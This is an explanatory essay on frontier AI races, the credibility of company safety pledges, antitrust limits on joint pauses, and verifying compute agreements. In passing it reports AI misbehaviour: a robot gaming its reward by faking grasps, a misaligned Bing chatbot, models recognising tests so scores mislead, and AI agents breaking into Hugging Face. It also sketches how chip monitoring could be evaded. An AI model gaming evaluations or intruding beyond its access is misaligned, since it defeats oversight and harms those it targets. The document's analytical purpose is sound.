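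Racing can also leave too little time for safety research to work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing companies that get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers that chance only to 53.6%. Limiting the share of computing power that all three can spend on capability research stretches the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the gap between the two policies is more informative than the percentages. A company that follows the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

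The same paper applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the companies race as fast as before because each still gains as much from speeding up.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that when there are more than a certain number of firms, each one races to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for that firm.

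### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, but without that information it has to settle on a moderate level of safety. This complicates the case for companies being open about their progress.

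Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, trace the result to the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. When luck matters a lot, even teams that know they are close don't find it worth risking an accident for a slight edge. When luck matters somewhat less, secrecy is the most dangerous condition, because a team may wrongly believe it is behind. Openness is the most dangerous only when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

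Fudenberg and Koh give a further reason for openness. In their model, firms can respond to each other over time, and the prospect of setting off a race discourages a firm from cheating. If a cheater can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough.

Openness therefore seems useful in a slowdown, when firms need to see that others are complying, but it is more dangerous in the last stage of a close race, when nobody intends to hold back. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development, which supports this concern.

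### Four ways alignment work can backfire

Alignment work can also increase danger in ways that don't involve competition between rivals. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four problems for governments and charities that fund this work.

Alignment work may speed up capabilities more than safeguards. Methods that make a model safer often make it more useful, which brings in money for the next model. Interpretability research can also suggest better designs, and one team said its work on models that handle longer texts depended on such research. Guest and colleagues recommend that public funders choose projects that mainly reduce large-scale risks, since companies already have good reason to make their products useful. Outside experts should challenge applicants' claims, and researchers might share some findings only with people working on safeguards,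 though this makes the findings harder to check.

Safety research may give people a false sense that a system, or AI in general, is safe. In one early experiment, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A technique may also work well on today's systems and fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't train its Bing chatbot to be less blatantly misaligned, because the chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to the problem. They propose outside audits, clear statements about whether a method should work on more capable systems, and ways for developers to restrict or withdraw a system after release.

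**The dangerous valley.** A partly aligned system may be safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose a firm gains 1 from a safe release and loses 2 in a catastrophe, while the rest of society gains 1 and loses 100. The firm benefits from releasing the system if the risk of catastrophe is below 33%, but society as a whole benefits only if it is below about 2%. Research that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% therefore leads the firm to release a system it would otherwise have held back, even without a rival. Guest and colleagues recommend licences that let a regulator block such releases, and strong security to keep reckless actors from stealing the system. They also suggest that developers could agree to give away profits above a very high level, to reduce the reward for taking the risk.

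When the principal is bad, the problem is misuse, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also describe. The remedies are to keep malicious people away from large computing clusters and the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to deter or limit misuse through criminal law and better defences.

Guest and colleagues are confident that funders can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. But nearly all the remedies are institutional, so the benefit depends partly on regulators, auditors and secure companies that don't all exist yet. A more pessimistic forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, adds that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety methods for financial reasons. If only cautious companies pay for such methods, the research may help the reckless ones pull ahead.

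Measuring the risk accurately matters as much as reducing it, because a false sense of security makes the outcome in the worked example worse. If both countries believe that a technique has cut the risk to 20% when it is still 50%, they still abandon restraint, and the risk of extinction rises from 10% to 50%.

### Agreeing on where the danger begins

Experiments on climate change suggest that measuring a danger precisely can make cooperation much easier. If ten countries must together pay 50 to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 20, and nine have paid 5 each, the tenth gains by paying 5 to avoid losing 20. This is a stag hunt with more players, in which everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable outcomes.

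Now suppose the amount the ten countries need to pay to prevent the disaster could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each unit a country pays lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to that country and 2 to the group but costs the country 1. Every country does better by paying nothing, so the disaster happens, although all ten would gain if each paid 10. Uncertainty about the threshold has produced a prisoner's dilemma, which uncertainty about the size of the loss need not do. If the disaster might cost each country anything from 10 to 30, the average is still 20, and paying 5 to reach a known threshold still makes sense.

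*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this reasoning with groups of people. When participants knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to act together to avoid it, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. When they were uncertain where it was, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports the same pattern across several experiments, but adds that people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

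In their follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large. Their participants behaved much as predicted. In the example with ten countries, the dividing line is a range of 20. If the total needed to avoid disaster lies somewhere between 42 and 58, each unit a country contributes lowers the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points, which is worth more to that country than the unit costs. Narrowing the range from 25 to 15 therefore makes an agreement possible, but narrowing it from 100 to 50 achieves nothing by itself.

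For AI, this suggests that risk evaluation could help rival governments reach agreement as well as warn individual developers. If tests showed these governments roughly which capabilities were too dangerous to build, they might find it easier to agree not to build them. The follow-up also implies that modest improvements in testing could have little effect on negotiations until the remaining uncertainty is quite small.

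The comparison has limits. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that uncertainty about climate thresholds would have to fall almost to zero, which he considers impossible. AI may not have a single threshold, since the risk probably rises gradually with capability. In the experiments, generous participants could make up for stingy ones, but a single developer can cause a catastrophe by building a dangerous system. The participants also won no prize for crossing the threshold first. A danger line in AI would help most if everyone believed that crossing it was close to fatal, because there would be no prize worth racing for.

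Better evaluation could also end a slowdown. Suppose the two countries in the worked example put the risk of a hasty launch at 50% because they think it is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Restraint is stable while they don't know which. If tests show the risk is 80%, they have even more reason to hold back, but if it is 20%, each would rather rush, although a race would still be twice as dangerous as restraint. They would therefore do well to agree on penalties before they see the results.

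## What makes a safety promise credible

An agreement between two governments to penalize rushed AI development works only if each believes the other would really pay the penalty. The safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 raise the same problem, because rivals, regulators and the public must judge whether a company will keep its word when doing so becomes expensive.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

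In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet, but will have no reason to do so once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could expose it if the victim talked. The victim benefits from giving up the freedom to talk without consequences, because only then does the kidnapper have a reason to believe his promise.

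This reasoning gives a simple test. Let G be what someone gains by breaking a promise, p the chance that others find out, and L what the promise-breaker then loses. The promise is credible if:

p × L > G

Suppose each week's head start is worth 100 million dollars to Firm A, and its safety work takes four weeks. Skipping the work would gain the firm 400 million. If outsiders would notice half the time, and exposure would cost 500 million in fines and lost customers, the expected loss is only 250 million, so rivals have little reason to believe Firm A's promise to do the work. This calculation leaves out conscience, which leads many people to keep their promises, but rivals can't easily observe a manager's conscience.

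In a 1997 article on foreign policy signals, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by staking their standing with voters on a public pledge. They sink costs when they take on an expense up front that they can't recover whatever they do later, for instance by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this makes war more likely.

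Tying hands raises L, the loss from breaking the promise. Sinking costs doesn't, because the money is gone whether or not the promise is kept, but it shows observers that the promiser cares enough to pay. Sinking costs can also lower G, the gain from breaking the promise, because a company that has already built its safeguards saves little by leaving them switched off.

There are several ways to make a promise more credible, and each has a weakness:

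- **Law.** A court or regulator punishes the breach, and the same rule can bind rivals. Legislators can repeal it.
- **Penalties agreed in advance**, such as the fishing crews' deposits. Someone has to prove the breach and collect the money.
- **Handing the decision to an outsider**, such as a licensed tester who can block a release. This works only if the company can't dismiss the outsider.
- **Costly action in advance.** Circumstances may change after the company has paid.
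- **Reputation.** Customers and staff leave a company that breaks its word. A company that expects to win a decisive lead has less reason to care.
- **Conditional promises.** "I will if you will" removes the fear of being the only one to hold back. Everyone has to be able to see what the others do.

Amodei relies heavily on reputation. He writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to please Anthropic and so mislead its rivals about how much it matters. Such pressure is also more likely to spread a practice that is easy to adopt than one that would make a company lose its lead.

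*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) studies a mixture of free choice and penalties using an evolutionary game, a model in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. Firms race for a prize and can go faster by taking risks, but they may lose everything. Punishing every risk-taker can make society worse off when the risk is small and the benefits of speed are large. If firms can instead choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and only signatories who break it are punished, the outcome is good for society in every version of a short race that the paper considers. This holds whether other firms or an institution punish them.

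The result depends on the sanctions, so it doesn't support unenforced voluntary pledges. Sanctions also require someone to notice the breach. In the underlying model, a disaster destroys the careless firm's own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt people who had no part in the race.

### Company safety policies

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific protective step if a specific danger sign appears, for example in a capability test. Anthropic published the first well-known set in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the following eight months.

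In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. Twenty companies eventually signed, and in 2025 METR counted only twelve with a published policy. The others suffered little beyond some bad publicity.

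Anthropic kept an if-then promise in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that its policy called for. Breaking the promise would have contradicted its own published test results, and keeping it was fairly easy because the protections were ready. The episode is good evidence that such promises work when the safeguard already exists, but weaker evidence of what a company does when it can keep its promise only by stopping development or release.

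OpenAI had prepared for that situation a month earlier, in its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Relaxing the safeguards under these conditions no longer counts as breaking the promise.

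OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones is defensible. Few people would have believed a promise to lose the race rather than relax a safeguard, and stating the exception openly makes the rest of the commitment easier to believe. But the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful rival. If each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If all six companies had similar clauses, one such release could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

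Anthropic's promise to pause lasted until February 2026, when the company dropped the core pledge of its scaling policy, as Frontier Voices' *Competition* notes. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that month that the company now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

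Anthropic didn't break its promise to pause, because it could rewrite the policy instead. When a company can amend its own promise, the promise is only as strong as the embarrassment of amending it. For Anthropic, that meant some critical coverage and perhaps losing the trust of some employees, while keeping the promise might one day have meant losing its place among the leading companies. Tying hands, in Fearon's sense, carries this risk. If Anthropic had bound itself so firmly in 2023 that it could not revise the policy, it might have been unable to respond as less careful companies overtook it.

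### From a conditional pause to a training halt

By June 2026, Anthropic had turned to conditional promises. In an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own more capable successors), it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's reason, which is that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge as one "that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival would always refuse.

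The objection is partly right. If five rivals would each independently agree to pause with probability 0.7, all five would agree only 17% of the time. But a conditional promise can be useful in a stag hunt, where each player is looking for a reason to trust the others, and making one requires no sacrifice. In June there was no way to check whether rivals had paused, so Anthropic could never be caught breaking its word, because it could always say that the condition hadn't been met.

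After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI stopped its reinforcement learning, slowed other development and suspended work on its next Astra model. In late September, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

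These halts delayed OpenAI's work, so they are sunk costs in Fearon's sense and better evidence of concern than a statement would be. But OpenAI had not promised when it would stop or what would let it start again, so nobody could have accused it of resuming too soon. The halts show that OpenAI will stop after a serious and public failure, which is weaker than a commitment to stop before one.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that senior executives were among the signers. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed,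 including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

The statement binds neither its signers nor their employers, but it matters for credibility because AI companies compete hard for researchers. If a few hundred of a company's staff were prepared to leave over a broken safety promise, L would be large. But nobody promised to leave, so an executive would have to guess how many would.

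### The September essay and the White House accord

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further, setting out three steps: embedded evaluators in every leading company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the evaluators let others check what Anthropic does, but that slowing down still depended on other people.

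Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) criticises the essay but finds this one commitment credible because it costs money, exposes confidential information and restricts managers' freedom. The evaluators may publish unfavourable findings, so expelling them would attract attention. If they stay, they make Anthropic's other promises more credible.

The replies came within hours. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and committed OpenAI to evaluators with similar access. His was the only reply containing a promise he could later be shown to have broken. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that he didn't outline any policy. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

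Seventeen days later, at the White House, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
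- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and names no auditors. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticizes the accord's wording. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and the negotiator finds the word "will" only in their promise to meet regularly.

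The last point is slightly unfair, since the companies also declare in the text that they are "committed to doing this". But they give no dates or measures, and terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are undefined, so it would be hard to show that any company had failed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the promise changes almost nothing, but it is quite credible because the companies would gain almost nothing by breaking it.

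A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include companies that advertise safeguards they don't have. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. This gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but also a reason to promise less.

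### Anthropic's delay

The delay Amodei announced in his 30 November essay moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

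Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that the delay happened, since Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Some evidence comes from the prospectus for its share listing, filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was moved. Securities law thus makes the delay believable, but doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay again.

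How much Anthropic lost by the delay is harder to judge. If its lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but this is poor evidence of how investors saw the essay, because Anthropic joined major stock indexes at the same time, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic probably lost more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

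Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors is meant to give human researchers time to study the model. Amodei presents it as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend that, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the minimum he proposes. He also calls it an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise, and few outsiders would notice if a team used the model to help build its successor on day ten.

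A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recommended a policy of flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

### How a law binds everyone at once

If a law makes all companies do the same safety work, each still pays for the work but loses less ground to competitors than it would by slowing down alone. This lowers G for every company, while the penalty raises L. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei himself as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

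California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires them to report critical incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers. The law makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them and can revise them if it publishes its reasons. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy, which he takes as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

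New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A first violation can cost up to 1 million dollars. For the smallest company covered, that is about 18 hours' revenue, so the fine alone would not deter a company that expected a violation to save it weeks. The reports probably matter more, because customers, courts and other regulators can learn from them what went wrong.

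Illinois signed its law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits raise p because the company is no longer the only judge of whether it followed its framework. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of the three laws called the recent incidents a warning shot.

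Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals since then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

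- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is a form of greenlighting.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders unintentionally. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

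Eighteen months is longer than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet. Even if Congress acted quickly, companies' voluntary promises would have to cover the gap.

### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could try to fill that gap by agreeing to slow down. In the United States, such an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, which is called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

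A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered public safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks that judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on this could face years of litigation and triple damages, and federal officials can't stop states from suing.

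The legal risk rises with the credibility of the arrangement. Felstead takes several versions of a scheme in which a company pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause similar work:

| Version | How firmly it binds | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Hardly at all | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Fairly firmly | Intermediate |
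| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Most firmly | High |

A pause would be more likely to hold if the agreement included duties to notify, inspections and consequences for breaking it. A plaintiff would use the same features to prove that competitors had made an illegal deal. Punishment by fellow firms, which works in the model by Han and his colleagues, would be especially hard to defend in court.

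AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrower, covering joint work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different way to structure safety talks.

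The two sides are partly talking about different things. Officials mean sharing information about attacks and weaknesses, which the government said in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop new models. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Many welcomed official guidance, including quick replies to companies that describe a plan and ask whether it is lawful. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it can't stop a customer or a state from suing.

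A statute would best answer the antitrust objection. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, complying would not be a conspiracy. The obstacle that antitrust law poses to private agreements is therefore a reason to adopt public rules. Until such rules exist, companies can still slow down separately, do joint safety research, and let outsiders publish what each has done. This lets each company decide its own pace, in keeping with antitrust law, and gives the others some reason to trust it.

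### Do the rules protect incumbents?

A law avoids the antitrust problem, but critics can say that the biggest companies want regulation because it hurts their competitors more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Amodei's plan with the classic strategy of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The article also suggests that Amodei plays both parts in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", where moral campaigners and people who profit from a rule both support it.

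The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation will strangle new companies because only rich ones can afford to comply. AI Central similarly argues that if Congress turned the accord's four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build the whole apparatus.

The charge is plausible for fixed costs. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year takes 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies, as the RAISE Act does, and Amodei's proposals cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier. That protects start-ups, but a company just above the threshold would still bear a heavier burden than Anthropic relative to its revenue.

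Unlike fixed costs, limits on speed may or may not protect incumbents, depending on their design. If only the most capable models have to wait, followers can catch up, which is why Anthropic warned that a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers. A limit that holds everyone to the same pace would preserve the leaders' advantage.

Two of Amodei's positions also don't fit the charge well. A company seeking protection would normally want one federal standard that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity for firms that comply with it. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the rules. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, but a rule that suits Anthropic can also reduce risk, and legislators can judge whether it does from evidence such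 as the reports on the Hugging Face incident.

Il Foglio's more substantial objection is that the incident may call for simpler remedies: certified containment of test environments, minimal access rights for agents, fast incident reports and full liability for negligent releases. Companies could promise all of these without slowing down, and outsiders could check most of them. These measures would probably have made the July intrusion less likely. Amodei's case for pacing also depends on the claim that such precautions will not be enough for future systems.

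### What technical work adds

Technical work can make a promise credible without any new penalty. Firm A stood to gain 400 million dollars by skipping four weeks of safety work, against an expected loss of 250 million. If researchers cut the work to one week, the firm would gain only 100 million by skipping it, so the same expected loss would be enough to make its promise credible.

In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their filters to stop a model from helping people make weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. A version from January 2026 added roughly 1%. A company under commercial pressure is much less likely to abandon a safeguard with the smaller overhead, and less likely to rewrite the policy that requires it.

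Better tests make promises easier to check. Suppose a company promises to pause when a model scores 70 on a scale of dangerous capability, but its test can be wrong by 15 points in either direction. The true figure for a model that scores 75 could be anywhere from 60 to 90. The company can continue and claim that the true figure was probably below 70, and no one can show that it broke its promise. If the test were accurate to within 2 points, a score of 75 would show that the model had crossed the line. Anthropic faced this kind of uncertainty with Claude Opus 4 and chose the cautious reading, but its policy depended on the company's willingness to do so.

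Precise tests don't help if a company can choose which ones to run. Mowshowitz doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Models that recognise tests add to the problem, because a low score may only mean that the model recognised the test. A commitment that names the test, who runs it, the threshold and the step that follows is harder to evade than one to "manage risks responsibly", but only if the test measures what it is meant to.

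Faster progress in capabilities can also make promises less credible. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If this faster progress doubled the value of a week's head start, Firm A would gain 800 million dollars by skipping four weeks of safety work, and deterring it would take twice the expected loss. If the work were cut to one week, the gain would be 200 million, still less than the expected loss of 250 million. If the value of a week doubled again, even the one-week promise would no longer be credible.

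## How rivals can check what each other is doing

A penalty for breaking an agreement deters a country only if it thinks others might notice. In the example of the two countries, once research had made haste safer, the expected penalty had to exceed 0.17 for a country to show restraint. If the rival would notice a secret project 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.57, more than half the value of a future the country leads. If the rival would notice 88% of the time, a penalty of 0.20 is enough.

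Verification means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement. In a stag hunt, it can work without any penalty for cheating. Before the research, each country needed to be only about 57% confident that the other was holding back, and trustworthy inspectors could provide that confidence. The inspectors would have to report quickly, though, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down if a cheater stays hidden for too long.

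Much of the difficulty in checking what a rival is doing is technical. The chips that train a dangerous model can also answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and the building looks the same from outside in each case. The finished model is a file that someone can copy. Inspectors therefore need instruments that show how chips are being used and tests that measure what a model can do, and neither can expose the inspected party's trade secrets. An agreement might limit a developer's use of computing power or the capabilities of its models, or it might require that the models be safe. Computing power is the easiest of these to check, and safety is the hardest.

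### Watching the hardware

Advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers, so inspectors can begin with sales records. If buyers have to report each chip's location and any transfer to a register, a government can compare the number of chips a rival declares with the number that factories shipped. The register would miss chips smuggled before it began and chips that a country makes secretly for itself.

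Large groups of chips are hard to hide. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, a hundred thousand of them would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can photograph a site like that, and grid operators know where the power goes. Ten thousand chips would draw only 15 megawatts and attract much less notice, but the same run would take more than nine months. A cheater can therefore hide better by using fewer chips, but the resulting delay is part of what the other side wanted.

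Finding the chips doesn't show what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that could show this. Some run on the chips, some use separate equipment and some rely on people.

The main on-chip idea is a workload certificate, a record of the program the chip ran. The chip signs the record with a secret key stored inside it, so the owner can't alter the record afterwards. But the owner has the chip for years and can try to extract the key, and a government may suspect that a foreign manufacturer has built in a back door.

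Separate monitoring equipment avoids some of this mistrust because both sides can take it apart before installing it. Network taps record the traffic between machines, which can help inspectors tell whether thousands of chips are training one model, since those chips have to exchange results constantly and chips answering separate customers exchange much less. Analog sensors measure quantities such as electricity use, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing the chips did without relying on the owner's software.

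Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would record the code, the data and the state of the model at regular points, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen segments and compare the results. If a developer falsified 2% of the segments, checking 100 segments at random would expose it 87% of the time, and checking 200 would expose it 98% of the time. In a training run of 10,000 segments, checking 200 repeats only 2% of the computing. A sealed machine could do the comparison and report only whether the results match, which would protect the developer's methods.

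Repeating a developer's declared work as a check works only if the same calculation gives the same answer twice. Small rounding differences accumulate when many chips add numbers in a varying order, so engineers have to make the machines behave identically or decide how large a difference to tolerate. Repeating the declared work also can't reveal a run that the developer left out of the records. Inspectors need sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did.

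People are the remaining source of evidence. Suppose 300 people work on a secret project, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them reports it within a year. In a country that imprisons whistleblowers, each person's chance of reporting may be close to zero, and then even a large staff is unlikely to produce a report.

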